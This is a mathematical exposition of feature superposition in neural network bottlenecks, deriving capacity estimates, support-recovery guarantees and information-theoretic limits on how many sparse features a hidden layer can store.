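The contribution from held features grows as r². Its rate of increase is therefore twice the average cost, and the minimum lies at half the break-even number:

r = m E[v²]/(4 Var(v) p log(1/p)).

For values spread evenly between zero and some maximum, E[v²]/(4 Var(v)) equals 1, so the formula becomes exactly m/(p log(1/p)). In the example, this gives about 2,170 features. The table shows the total for a network with n = 5,000.

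| Features held | Error from held features | Error from dropped features | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 53.3 | 56.4 |
| 2,171 | 14.5 | 37.7 | 52.2 |
| 3,000 | 27.6 | 26.7 | 54.3 |
| 4,343 | 57.9 | 8.8 | 66.7 |
| 5,000 | 76.8 | 0 | 76.8 |

When the network stores 2,171 features, each has an expected error of about 0.0067, half the error from dropping it. Storing one more feature would add an error of 0.0067 for that feature and three millionths for each of the others, or another 0.0067 across all of them. Together these equal the 0.0133 of error avoided by not dropping it. At 4,343 features, the total error is the same as if the network stored nothing.

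"Held" is therefore a generous word at the optimum, because about half the variance of each held feature remains unexplained. A stricter standard gives a much smaller count. To leave at most a fraction ε of the variance unexplained, the cost of holding a feature must be at most ε times the cost of dropping it. When r isn't much larger than m, the full Welch bound replaces r in the cost by about r − m, so the limit is

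r ≈ m + ε m E[v²]/(2 Var(v) p log(1/p)).

With 100 dimensions and p = 0.01, the formula allows about 530 features at R² = 0.9 and about 140 at R² = 0.99. The stricter standard allows only about 40 more features than the 100 that fit without overlap, although the number of features depends on p in the same way.

### The critical width

The same calculation can be read as a condition on the width. Guo and colleagues define the critical width m* as the smallest width at which all n features receive a direction of appreciable length. In the approximation this happens when the best r reaches n. Since pn = k and 1/p = n/k,

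m* = (4 Var(v)/E[v²]) k log(n/k).

For values spread evenly over 0 to 2, the predicted critical width is k log(n/k). With n = 5,000 and p = 0.01, k is 50 and the critical width is about 230. A network of width 100 should hold fewer than half of the features. Because all the features are equally frequent and equally important, nothing in the data determines which ones the network drops.

Below the critical width, the best r is proportional to m, so every added dimension makes room for the same number of features. The average loss per feature is then

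p E[v²] (1 − r/(2n)),

which falls in a straight line as m grows. Above m*, there are no more features to add. Extra dimensions only reduce the interference, and the average loss becomes

2 Var(v) k² log(n/k)/(nm).

Liu and colleagues argue that the loss declines as 1/m because interference enters it through the squared overlaps between directions, which average about 1/m. In the example, the total error falls from 66.7 at very small widths to 33.3 at the critical width, and doubling the width from there halves it to 16.7.

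The two expressions have the same value and slope at m*, where each equals half the loss from dropping every feature. This fits the continuous transition that Guo and colleagues describe, in which the share of features held rises smoothly to 1 instead of jumping. Well below m*, the loss is roughly proportional to the number of active features, k, because most of it comes from dropped features. Above m*, it grows roughly as k², because more active features mean both more outputs to get wrong and more interference on each.

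The critical width has the same form as the compressed-sensing limit, k log(n/k), but deriving it requires no recovery guarantee and no inputs chosen to confuse the decoder. In compressed sensing, recovery fails below the limit, whereas m* is the width at which dropping features no longer reduces average error. A network could hold more features than the formula gives, but its loss would be higher.

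### Why the constant is unreliable

The expansion assumed that the bias was small, so that the cut-off left active features almost untouched. At the optimum this isn't true. Substituting the best r into the formula for the bias gives

B = E[v²]/√(2 Var(v)),

which is 1.63 for values between 0 and 2. The average value is only 1. With the gain that the formula prescribes, about 2.2, the readout would return zero for any active value below 0.73 in the absence of noise. Making the features rarer doesn't help, since neither p nor m appears in the expression for B.

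The scaling survives because it needs much less than the full expansion. As p gets small, the noise becomes narrow compared with the threshold, and the threshold needed to silence inactive outputs is t = σ√(2 log(1/p)). The error on an active feature then depends only on t and on the distribution of values. Since

t² = 2 E[v²] × p r log(1/p)/m,

the quantities p, r and m enter only in the combination p r log(1/p)/m. Minimizing the total error sets this combination to some constant C, so r = C m/(p log(1/p)) whatever the exact shape of the error curve. The expansion gets this shape slightly wrong, and therefore gets C wrong.

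It is possible to restore the cut-off in this limit and calculate C directly. With the best gain for each threshold, the part of E[v²] that the readout recovers from an active feature with values spread over 0 to 2 is

(2 − t)(4 + t)²/24.

Holding r features saves rp times this amount. The saving is greatest at t ≈ 1.43, which gives C ≈ 0.77 instead of 1. In the running example, the estimate would drop from 2,170 features to about 1,670. The correction is modest here partly by chance.

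The expansion wrongly predicts that features with nearly equal values are easier to hold. Its constant, C = E[v²]/(4 Var(v)), is 3.25 for values spread over 0.5 to 1.5, more than three times the figure for 0 to 2, and the predicted capacity grows without limit as the spread shrinks to zero. Guo and colleagues found the opposite in trained networks, where the critical width falls as the spread grows. Their full approximation, minimized numerically without assuming a small bias, predicts the right trend.

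With the cut-off restored, C is about 0.53 for values between 0.5 and 1.5, compared with 0.77 for values between 0 and 2. It tends to 1/2 as all active values become equal. A wide spread helps near capacity because the threshold there is high enough to remove a feature of average strength. A threshold well above 1 removes all the active values if they are close to 1, but if some reach 2, the strongest still get through, and those account for most of the squared error. The network can then tolerate more interference by discarding the weak ones.

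When the network has more dimensions than it needs, the bias is small, so nearly all active values pass the cut-off. The main error is then the distortion that a single gain can't correct, which grows with Var(v). A wider spread in v therefore raises the loss of a wide network, even though it lowers the width needed to hold every feature.

### Which assumptions the derivation needs

The logarithm depends on the Gaussian tail. For any given number of active features, the interference has an upper limit, but it is too high to use as the bias. With 20 features active, overlaps of about 0.1 and values up to 2, the interference could reach 4 if every term had the same sign and maximum value, while its typical size is about 0.5. If the limit were low enough to use, a bias equal to it would keep every inactive output at zero, and the bias would not have to increase as features became rarer at a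 fixed level of interference. Instead, the readout has to allow for rare large values of the interference, and the Gaussian distribution determines how rare they are.

Training can make large positive interference rarer than a Gaussian distribution predicts. Guo and colleagues trained networks in which all directions had the same length but could point anywhere, and reconstructed the interference from the measured overlaps. At large m/n, the distribution had a thinner tail on the positive side, where interference leaks through, so the Gaussian formula somewhat overestimated the loss. This asymmetry disappears as m/n goes to zero. At the predicted capacity, m/n is p log(1/p), which is 0.05 at p = 0.01 and 0.007 at p = 0.001, so the Gaussian assumption becomes more accurate as features get sparser.

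Equal lengths and evenly spread directions matter less. In the same networks, the mean squared overlap fell to the Welch bound, and even random directions exceed it by only a few per cent when r is much larger than m. Treating all features alike naturally produces equal lengths, but the lengths differ when some features are more frequent than others.

The assumption of independence is harder to drop. It lets us add the variances of the interference terms, and it keeps the number of active features close to its average. If features tend to appear together, some inputs have far more interference than others, but the bias must be the same for every input. When Guo and colleagues kept the average number of active features at 20 out of 10,000 but increased the variation around it, the critical width grew. Correlation doesn't always reduce capacity, however. If all features appear together and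 have the same value, one dimension is enough to recover them all.

Mathematicians have proved less than these formulas suggest. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) study a closely related model. It replaces the ReLU and bias with an odd power, such as the cube, and its feature values are negative as often as positive. For a broad class of such values, they prove that the network can reduce the total error by at most a constant times m, however many features there are. Without overlapping directions, the reduction is only of order pm. The approximate theory for the ReLU network gives a reduction between the two, of order m/log(1/p).

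## Detecting features that are only on or off

Theorems can replace these approximations if every active feature has the value 1 and the goal is identifying which features are active (support recovery). The bias can then shrink active outputs without harm, and only has to set the threshold above the interference on inactive features and below the readings of active ones.

### A guarantee for random inputs

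Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a simple choice of bias recovers the entire support of a random input with high probability. For directions of length 1, their bias is

bᵢ = −1/2 − p Σⱼ≠ᵢ wᵢ·wⱼ.

The sum cancels the average interference, and the −1/2 puts the cut-off halfway between off and on. Before the cut-off, output i is then

(xᵢ − 1/2) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)(xⱼ − p).

The expression in the first brackets is 1/2 for an active feature and −1/2 for an inactive one. The rest is how far the interference is from its average. If that amount is smaller than 1/2 for every feature, all n outputs have the right sign. When the directions add up to zero, the bias is −1/2 + p for every feature.

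The proof bounds the interference with Bernstein's inequality, which limits the chance that a sum of independent terms strays far from its mean. It needs the variance of the sum and the size of the largest term. The variance is at most k/m if the set of directions, or dictionary, is tight, meaning that the directions cover all m dimensions evenly. No term is larger than μ, the largest overlap between any two directions. For a single feature, the inequality gives

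P(interference differs from its average by 1/2 or more) ≤ 2 exp(−1/(8(k/m + μ/6))).

The chance that at least one of the n features fails is at most n times this. Setting the total to a permitted failure probability δ and solving for k/m gives the condition

k/m ≤ 1/(8 log(2n/δ)) − μ/6.

So if μ is well below 1/log n, the readout recovers the support whenever k is well below m/log n. The result applies to any given dictionary, including a trained one, because it depends only on properties we can calculate from W. If the dictionary is not quite tight, the largest eigenvalue of WWᵀ replaces n/m in the variance.

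If a million features each have p = 10⁻⁴, 100 are active on average. Allowing one input in a hundred to fail (δ = 0.01) makes log(2n/δ) about 19.1. Without the overlap term, the condition then requires 8 × 100 × 19.1, or about 15,300 dimensions, which works out to about 65 features per dimension.

Guaranteeing accurate values requires far more dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that keeping every output within e of its true value multiplies the main term by 1/e². With e = 0.1, the example would need about 1.5 million dimensions, more than the number of features, so superposition would be pointless.

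### What the overlap term adds

Tightness alone can't guarantee recovery. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives the example of a dictionary made of several copies of the same m perpendicular directions. It is perfectly tight and its mean squared overlap equals the Welch bound, but no decoder can distinguish a feature from its copy. The overlap term excludes such dictionaries because their μ is 1.

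In the example with a million features, the right-hand side of the condition is positive only if μ is below 0.039. The smallest possible μ is about 1/√m. At that value, the term adds roughly 3,500 dimensions, for a total of 18,800.

Random directions do much worse. A million of them form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and the largest overlap between any two is about 7/√m in m dimensions. In 15,300 dimensions that is 0.057, which is too large to satisfy the theorem's condition, so there is no guarantee. Random directions need about 59,000 dimensions to satisfy it, even if we treat the dictionary as exactly tight.

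Most of this increase comes from the method of proof. Bernstein's inequality uses only the largest overlap, although very few pairs overlap nearly that much. If exactly 100 features are active and the interference is Gaussian with variance k/m, about 12,600 dimensions are enough for the same failure probability.

Borobia and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging over dictionaries as well as inputs. For random directions and a random support of size k, they show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest interference on any of the n features is at most a constant times √(k log(n/δ)/m). A cut-off at 1/2 therefore works if this bound is below 1/2. In a dictionary of m² features, it recovers supports of size up to a constant times m/log m, with a failure probability below m⁻¹⁰ when m is large.

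The theorem doesn't specify the constant, and its probability covers the joint draw of dictionary and input, so it establishes nothing definite about a particular dictionary, unlike the condition of Ivanitskiy and colleagues. Borobia and colleagues also measured how many active features random dictionaries could handle at four widths. A curve proportional to m/log m explained 98.8 per cent of the variation, but a straight line explained 96.4 per cent, so the measurements provide little evidence for the logarithmic factor.

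### Why log n appears in place of log(1/p)

Both logarithms come from the Gaussian tail, but they correspond to different tolerances for false alarms, which are inactive features that give a positive output. If every output has to be right, the expected number of false alarms among roughly n inactive features must be well below one, so each feature's chance of one must be below 1/n.

Mean squared error only requires false alarms to be rare compared with active features, so the earlier derivation allowed each inactive output a leak of order p, or k/n. Because n = k × (1/p), log n exceeds log(1/p) by log k. In the example, log n is 13.8, log(1/p) is 9.2 and log k is 4.6.

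At fixed p, the capacity estimate based on mean squared error grows in proportion to the width m. Getting every output right with the cut-off at the midpoint requires about 8pn log n dimensions for n features, so the number of features per dimension falls as the width grows. At p = 0.001, it falls from 13.2 at a width of 1,000 to 7.9 at a width of a million.

### Moving the cut-off

The midpoint is a poor place for the cut-off when most features are inactive, because it treats a missed feature and a false alarm as equally likely. Suppose the interference is Gaussian with variance k/m. An inactive feature exceeds a cut-off t with a probability that falls roughly as exp(−t²m/(2k)). For false alarms to be rare compared with active features, this must be below p, which requires

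m > (2/t²) k log(1/p).

With the cut-off at t = 1/2, the required m is 8k log(1/p). Raising t towards 1 reduces it towards 2k log(1/p), a quarter as much. A cut-off above 1, the true value of an active feature, would miss more than half of the active features. As features get rarer, the required m/k increases and the noise gets narrower, so t can approach 1 while the share of active features missed still tends to zero. Replacing 1/p with n in the calculation for t = 1/2 gives 8k log n, the requirement for getting every output right with that cut-off.

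The limit of 2k log(1/p) corresponds to a capacity of m/(2p log(1/p)). This agrees with the mean-squared-error derivation, whose constant also tends to 1/2 when all active features have the same value. In both cases, the limit is where a cut-off high enough to exclude inactive features starts to exclude active ones too.

For finite p, the best cut-off is the reading that is equally likely to come from an active feature and an inactive one:

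t = 1/2 + (k/m) log(1/p − 1).

In *Variable selection with Hamming loss*, Butucea, Ndaoud and colleagues (2015) studied the corresponding statistical problem, in which each entry of a sparse list has its own Gaussian noise. They prove that this cut-off gives the smallest worst-case expected number of errors among all rules that judge each entry by its own reading, as a ReLU readout does. The formula for the number of errors still holds if the readings are correlated, which matters here because all n readings come from the same hidden vector. Their result also covers active values above 1, although in the bottleneck larger values would also increase the interference.

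The Gaussian assumption is nearly exact for random directions. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a given hidden vector h, the readings of inactive features are independent Gaussian variables with variance ‖h‖²/m. This is close to k/m because ‖h‖² is close to k.

The table applies Butucea and colleagues' formula to a million features, exactly 100 of which are active. The smallest width is 2k log(1/p), and the next is twice that.

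| Width | Best cut-off | Active features missed per input | False alarms per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,842 | 1.00 | 50 | 8.9 |
| 3,684 | 0.75 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| 5,500 | 0.67 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 6,875 | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

At the limiting width, the readout misses half of the active features. At twice that width, it makes about nine errors for every 100 active features, and reducing them to one takes about three times the limiting width. The constant 2 therefore applies to very sparse features and is too optimistic at p = 10⁻⁴.

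The last width in the table is the threshold for getting every output right. To avoid false alarms among n − k inactive features, the cut-off must be at least √(2 log(n − k)) noise widths above 0. To avoid misses among k active features, it must be at least √(2 log k) noise widths below 1. Both conditions can hold only if

m ≥ k(√(2 log k) + √(2 log(n − k)))².

Li and colleagues prove that this threshold is sharp for random directions and a bias shared by all features. As the numbers get large, the chance of a fully correct output tends to one if the width is a fixed percentage above the threshold and to zero if it is a fixed percentage below. At the threshold, their recommended cut-off matches that of Butucea and colleagues.

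In the example, the threshold is 6,875 dimensions, where the best cut-off still produces about 0.2 errors per input. A cut-off at the midpoint would produce 17 false alarms at that width, and its threshold is about 11,100 dimensions.

The gain from moving the cut-off depends on k. If log k is negligible compared with log n, the threshold is 2k log n, again a quarter of the midpoint's 8k log n. But if p is fixed and n grows, the ratio of log k to log n approaches 1. The numbers of possible misses and possible false alarms are then nearly equal on a logarithmic scale, so the best cut-off returns to the midpoint and the constant rises to 8. In the example, the constant is about 5.

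### How the constant depends on the criterion

Li and colleagues turn such thresholds into capacities for a given m and k, assuming m is much larger than k log k. They find that log n can be as large as m/(2ck), where the constant c depends on the bias and on the criterion for success. The table gives c for two criteria. The first requires every output to be right with probability tending to one, and the second requires the expected number of wrong outputs to tend to zero. Their results also cover outputs that compute a simple logical function of several features, such as whether two features are both active.

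| What each output detects | All outputs right, best cut-off | All outputs right, midpoint | No expected errors, best cut-off | No expected errors, midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Both of two features | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| All of three features | 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| At least one of two features | 9 | 16 | 11.7 | 16 |
| At least two of three features | 9 | 16 | 17.5 | 24 |

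For single features, c = 1 corresponds to a width of 2k log n and c = 4 to 8k log n. For a given width and k, log n is inversely proportional to c, so a small change in c can have a large effect on n. A layer that could hold 10¹² features with the best cut-off could hold only about 1,000 with the midpoint. If p is given instead of k, moving the cut-off gains at most a factor of four.

If the expected number of errors tends to zero, so does the probability of any error, so the first criterion is at least as strict as the second. *Optimal variable selection and adaptive noisy Compressed Sensing* (2018), which covers noisy linear measurements, defines exact support recovery under both criteria and mainly studies the expected number of errors.

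For single features, c is the same whether the criterion is the expected number of errors or the probability that an input has any error, because each reading affects only one output. With pairs, one unusually high reading can cause errors in every pair that includes the feature. All of those errors add to the expected number, but they count as only one failed input under the other criterion. Li and colleagues simulated an extreme case with 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁶⁴, at 1.5 times the midpoint threshold for getting every pair right. All 4,096 simulated inputs gave fully correct outputs, yet the calculated expected number of errors was 2.8 × 10¹⁹, nearly all of it from inputs too rare to appear in the simulation.

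A much weaker criterion requires only that the share of wrong outputs tend to zero. Li and colleagues prove that this happens whenever m/k tends to infinity, with no logarithmic factor. But as with the raw mean squared error, a readout that always gives zero scores very well on this criterion when features are sparse. In another of their simulations of pairs, no input gave fully correct outputs, yet the expected share of wrong outputs was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

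### Guarantees for every possible input

The theorems so far allow a small share of inputs to fail. A guarantee for every input with at most k active features must also cover inputs whose active features are the ones that interfere most with a given output. When the overlaps are about 1/√m with random signs, they mostly cancel, and the interference is typically √(k/m). In the worst case, all k overlaps have the same sign and add up to k/√m, so keeping the interference below a fixed level limits k to the order of √m instead of m.

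Borobia and colleagues show that a cut-off at 1/2 recovers every set of k active features if kμ is below 1/2. They also show that for m² random directions in m dimensions, μ is very likely to be at most 6√(log m/m). With 100 million features in 10,000 dimensions, this bound guarantees recovery only when at most two features are active.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues find the exact condition for a shared matrix W and the best possible bias. For directions of length 1, it requires for every feature that

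(sum of its k largest positive overlaps) + (sum of its k − 1 largest negative overlaps, ignoring sign) < 1.

If the feature is off, the positive overlaps can raise its reading by the amount in the first brackets. If it is on, the other k − 1 active features can lower its reading from 1 by the amount in the second brackets. A working cut-off exists only if the highest possible "off" reading is below the lowest possible "on" reading. Checking this only requires sorting each feature's overlaps, whereas the corresponding test for compressed sensing decoders is hard to do.

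The condition has an exact solution for equiangular tight frames, which are tight dictionaries in which every overlap has the same size. That size, μ, is the square root of the Welch bound. Such a frame with more than m + 1 features always contains a feature with enough overlaps of each sign to produce the worst case. The condition is therefore (2k − 1)μ < 1, and the largest permitted k is

k = ⌊⌈√(m(n − 1)/(n − m))⌉/2⌋,

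where the inner brackets round up and the outer ones round down. This is about √m/2 when n is much larger than m.

The earlier dictionary of 50 features in 25 dimensions is one of these frames, with overlaps of 1/7. The formula gives k = 3, and some sets of four active features must fail, although the readout recovered one particular set of six. Equiangular tight frames exist only for special combinations of n and m, so they show what is possible at some sizes but not what every network can use.

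For Gaussian random directions, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the largest possible k is at least of order √(m/log n) and at most of order √m. By their bounds, it is between 5 and 415 for a million features in 15,300 dimensions. The lower order is probably correct when n is much larger than m, because the most harmful overlaps are then about √(2 log(n/k)) times as large as typical ones. In this example, a feature's dozen or so largest overlaps average about 4.4/√m, so the exact condition fails at about k = 15 for a typical feature and at a smaller k for features with unusually large overlaps.

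At the same width, about 100 active features cause almost no detection errors if they are chosen at random. There are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 features out of a million, and the sets that cause errors are too rare to matter when features are independent, as in the toy model. They could matter for real data if features that tend to occur together also have overlapping directions.

If p is fixed and detection must be guaranteed for every input with up to pn active features, n can grow only in proportion to √m/p. This falls below m once m is much larger than 1/p², which is 10,000 dimensions at p = 0.01. Superposition then offers no advantage under this criterion.

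However the directions are arranged, the required number of dimensions grows roughly quadratically with k. Garg and colleagues prove that for on/off features and k below √n, every dictionary needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(n/k) dimensions. This bound holds even if the readout uses different directions from the encoder, has any bias and applies any increasing function to each output.

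The proof uses the fact that a large table of overlaps with ones on the diagonal and rank at most m must contain some large entries off the diagonal. If m is too small, every sufficiently large group of features includes a pair with an overlap above 1/k. Turán's theorem about graphs then implies that some output has at least 2k overlaps of that size. At least k of them have the same sign, so when those features are active together, their interference is as large as the signal from an active feature.

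## Limits set by information theory

The number of features that the best possible decoder could recover from the hidden vector h depends on how precisely h represents real numbers. The logarithm in m/(p log 1/p) disappears at unlimited precision, leaving m/p, but it returns for every decoder once each dimension has a fixed number of usable bits.

### Continuous values at unlimited precision

The entropy of a random quantity is the average number of bits that the best code needs to record it. Recording whether a feature is on takes

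H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

bits, which is 0.081 at p = 0.01. If active values range evenly from 0 to 1, the first b binary digits of the value take another b bits, but only when the feature is active. The total is H(p) + pb. At p = 0.01, that is 0.018 bits per digit for ten digits and 0.011 for a hundred, and the figure tends to p as b grows. This limit is the information dimension, which Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1959. For a random number X it is

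d(X) = lim H(⌊NX⌋)/log₂ N as N → ∞,

where ⌊NX⌋ is X in steps of 1/N, rounded down. *Achieving the Fundamental Limit of Lossless Analog Compression via Polarization* (2023) describes it as the growth rate of entropy under ever finer quantization. For a mixture of discrete and continuous parts, it equals the weight of the continuous part. One feature therefore has dimension p, and n independent features have dimension pn = k.

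Yihong Wu and Sergio Verdú showed in *Rényi information dimension* (2010) that this number is also the limit on compression. *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (2011), their follow-up, gives the result for sparse inputs. If m/n is above p, a linear encoder and a suitable decoder can recover x exactly with a probability that tends to one as n grows. If m/n is below p, this is impossible. The number of features can therefore approach m/p, with no logarithmic factor.

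For example, if h has two dimensions and only one feature is active, h lies along that feature's direction. The angle of h identifies the feature, even among thousands, and its length gives the feature's value. If two features are active, many other pairs could produce the same h. A third dimension removes this ambiguity, because h then lies in the plane of the two active directions and almost never in the plane of another pair. In general, k + 1 dimensions are enough for k active features, as long as the decoder can search through all possible sets of k features.

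With m = 100 and p = 0.01, the limit is 10,000 features. The layer can't quite reach it, because the number of active features varies from input to input. With 10,000 features, an average of 100 are active, with a standard deviation of 10, so about half of all inputs have too many to recover. For 99 per cent of inputs to be recoverable, n has to drop to about 7,800. At a width of 10,000, meeting the same 99 per cent target lowers n by only about 2 per cent.

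The count doesn't depend on features being independent. György, Linder and Zeger (1999) show in *On the Rate-Distortion Function of Random Vectors and Stationary Sources* that when a random subset of a vector's coordinates is continuous and the rest are discrete, the vector's dimension is the expected number of continuous coordinates. Here that number is k, even if some features tend to appear together. This average is relevant to compressing many inputs jointly. But a bottleneck handles one input at a time, so it needs room for inputs with unusually many active features.

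Requiring robustness to small errors in h doesn't change the limit either. Wu and Verdú prove that whenever m/n is above p, there is a decoder that magnifies a change in h by at most a constant factor, however large n is. The logarithm in the theorem of Do Ba and colleagues comes from a different stability requirement, which concerns small extra entries in x and covers every input, while Wu and Verdú consider errors in h and typical sparse inputs.

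However, the constant factor can be enormous. At p = 0.01, the proof allows errors to grow more than a thousandfold at twice the minimum width, and by a factor of over 10²⁵ at 10 per cent above the minimum. Wu and Verdú think this bound is far too pessimistic. They also report a non-rigorous calculation from statistical physics for Gaussian noise of very small variance σ² in each hidden unit. For directions of length 1, it predicts a mean squared error of σ²m/(m − k) for each active feature, the same as if the decoder knew in advance which features were active. This is 2σ² at twice the minimum width and 11σ² at 10 per cent above it.

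### On/off features at unlimited precision

An on/off feature has no continuous part, so its information dimension is zero. The theorem therefore sets no limit on n, which is consistent with the earlier code that stored each feature as one binary digit of a single hidden unit.

Small amounts of noise make this code useless. With weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, h stays between 0 and 1. If only the first feature is on, h is 0.5. A disturbance of −0.001 changes it to 0.499, and the binary digits then show the first feature off and the next eight on. A decoder that accounted for the noise could look for the most plausible pattern near 0.499, but it still couldn't recover the later features, because their weights are too small. The tenth has a weight of just under 0.001, and the hundredth about 10⁻³⁰. If the noise is typically around 0.001, reading even the tenth feature is little better than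 guessing.

Spreading the features over many dimensions helps, but the problem returns as n grows. For on/off features, the magnification that Wu and Verdú guarantee is proportional to 2^(nH(p)/m). The exponent is the average number of bits per dimension, so each additional bit doubles the effect of an error in h. With m = 100 and p = 0.01, the guaranteed factor is about 450 for 10,000 features and more than 10²⁴ for 100,000.

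### A fixed number of bits per dimension

Shi and colleagues give a simple way to express limited precision. If each hidden unit stays between −R and R, and the decoder can only distinguish values at least δ apart, each unit has at most 1 + 2R/δ distinguishable values. The number of usable bits per dimension is then at most

B = log₂(1 + 2R/δ).

A range from −1 to 1 with a spacing of 0.1 has 21 values, or 4.4 bits.

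By the same count that Edmonds used for m bits, the whole layer has at most 2^(mB) distinguishable states. When n is large, nearly all inputs come from a set of about 2^(nH(p)) patterns of active features, and reliable recovery requires a different state for each. Therefore

n H(p) ≤ mB.

For small p, H(p) is about p log₂(e/p), so

n ≤ mB/(p log₂(e/p)).

This limit again contains the logarithm, and it holds for any encoder and decoder. At B = 1, m = 100 and p = 0.01, it is about 1,240 features.

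The two limits, m/p and mB/(p log₂(e/p)), are extremes of one formula. Suppose each dimension has b usable bits and the decoder must also recover b binary digits of every active value. Identifying the active features takes about log₂(e/p) bits for each of them, and each value takes another b. The limit becomes

n ≤ (m/p) × b/(b + log₂(e/p)).

At p = 0.01, identifying an active feature takes 8.1 bits. The table gives the limit for 100 dimensions.

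| Bits per dimension and per value | Largest number of features |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 |
| 8 | 4,980 |
| 32 | 7,980 |
| 100 | 9,250 |
| Unlimited | 10,000 |

When the precision is very high, nearly all the bits encode the features' values rather than their positions. At any fixed precision, positions eventually take up most of the bits as features become rarer. At p = 10⁻⁶, each position takes 21 bits, more than a feature's value would need for most uses.

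### Noise in the hidden layer

Noise limits precision more gradually than a fixed spacing does. For Gaussian noise, Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel gives

B = ½ log₂(1 + SNR),

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of the signal in a hidden unit divided by the variance of the noise. One bit per dimension requires a ratio of 3, and two bits require 15. Each further bit requires roughly four times the ratio, or half the noise in terms of standard deviation.

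The toy model has no noise, so this limit doesn't apply to it directly. In a real network, rounding could act as noise, and so could activity that the features don't account for.

In the bottleneck, the signal strength also depends on the number of features. If on/off features have directions of length 1, the signal variance in each hidden unit is about k/m, which rises with n. With m = 100, p = 0.01 and noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each unit, the limit is about 3,100 features. Reducing the noise to 0.01 raises it to about 8,000. Lengthening the directions has the same effect as reducing the noise, so the limit is meaningful only if something restricts their length.

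### Allowing some error

A decoder that may make mistakes needs less information. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest number of bits per feature that permits an average error of D. Wu and Verdú apply a theorem of Shannon's to the bottleneck problem, which gives the condition

n R(D) ≤ mB.

In the theorem, an encoder reaches this limit by compressing the input into bits and then adding redundancy to protect them from the noise. Such an encoder is generally nonlinear, so a linear bottleneck may hold fewer features.

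If the decoder may get a share D of on/off features wrong, the number of bits needed per feature is R(D) = H(p) − H(D) for D ≤ p. *Rate Distortion Behavior of Sparse Sources* (Weidmann and Vetterli, 2012) shows that this function approaches a straight line as p falls. As p approaches zero, the saving from allowing one error for every ten active features approaches a tenth of the bits. At p = 0.01 the saving is 14 per cent, which raises the limit at one bit per dimension from 1,240 to 1,440 features.

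The straight line corresponds to a simple scheme. An encoder can list the positions of the active features one after another until it runs out of bits, without a more elaborate code, and the features it doesn't reach are the errors. Tolerating a fixed share of errors therefore changes the constant in the capacity but not the logarithm.

For features with continuous values and mean squared error, Weidmann and Vetterli analyse a code that stores the positions of the active features separately from their values. They use Gaussian values because these are the hardest to compress for a given variance. Their method can also be applied to values spread evenly over 0 to 1. In that case, a decoder that receives only the positions and outputs 1/2 for every active feature can explain about three quarters of the variance. Reaching R² = 0.9 takes 0.7 bits per active feature on top of the bits for the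 positions, and reaching R² = 0.99 takes 2.3.

With m = 100, p = 0.01 and one bit per dimension, an ideal encoder and decoder could therefore hold at least 1,140 features at R² = 0.9 and 960 at R² = 0.99. The earlier estimate for a ReLU readout fell from 530 to 140 between the same two R² values, even though its hidden layer had unlimited precision. Much of that drop thus comes from the readout.

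Chang (2009), in *On the rate distortion function of Bernoulli Gaussian sequences*, shows that for small errors, no code can save more than very little over one that records the positions separately. The best earlier lower bound was H(p) below the upper bound, a gap equal to all the bits needed to record the positions. Chang raised the lower bound by p log₂(1/p), which closes 82 per cent of the gap at p = 0.01 and nearly all of it as p tends to zero.

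### Three counts for the same layer

The table compares the two information limits with the estimate from interference for m = 100 and p = 0.01.

| Formula | What it assumes | Features |
|---|---|---|
| m/p | Continuous values, exact recovery, unlimited precision, any decoder | 10,000 |
| mB/H(p) with B = 1 | On/off features, reliable recovery, one bit per dimension, any decoder | 1,240 |
| m/(p log 1/p) | Continuous values, lowest average error, unlimited precision, ReLU readout | 2,170 |

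The estimate of 2,170 features can be higher than the limit for any decoder because the two figures apply to different problems. The estimate assumes that hidden units are noiseless real numbers, which can each hold far more than one bit. Recording which of the 2,170 features are on takes about 175 bits, or 1.75 bits per dimension.

The estimate also allows much larger errors, and this alone would remove the conflict. At the optimum, about half the variance of each held feature remains unexplained. Weidmann and Vetterli note that when bits are scarce, it is better to encode only some of the active features. If values are spread over 0 to 1, a code could record only which features exceed 0.79 and output a typical value for each of them. This explains half the variance and takes 0.0215 bits per feature, or 47 bits for 2,170 features. At one bit each, 100 dimensions provide 100 bits, which would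 be enough for about 4,650 features at this accuracy.

A ReLU readout near capacity discards weak activations in much the same way.

### How much a threshold readout stores

For on/off features, a separate cut-off on each output needs a width of about 2k log(1/p), where the 2 comes from the Gaussian tail. Dividing the entropy of the input by this width gives the number of bits per dimension:

nH(p)/(2pn log(1/p)) ≈ log₂(e/p)/(2 log(1/p)).

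The readout gets 0.88 bits from each dimension at p = 0.01 and 0.80 bits at p = 10⁻⁴, and this tends to 1/(2 log 2), or about 0.72 bits, as p goes to zero. The figure is below one bit, even though the hidden layer has unlimited precision, because the readout treats interference as noise.

Only the limiting value describes successful detection. In the earlier example with a million features and 100 active, a width of 1,842 would give 0.80 bits per dimension if every output were correct. But the readout makes many errors at that width, and its on/off outputs contain only about 650 of the 1,470 bits in the input, or 0.35 per dimension. Doubling the width raises the total to about 1,330 bits, which is still only 0.36 per dimension.

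The limiting value of 0.72 bits equals ½ log₂ e. An ideal system could send that much through a hidden layer with a signal-to-noise ratio of e − 1, about 1.7, according to the capacity formula for Gaussian noise. A threshold readout of a noiseless layer therefore recovers only as much information as a perfect decoder could recover from a layer whose noise has more than half the variance of the signal.

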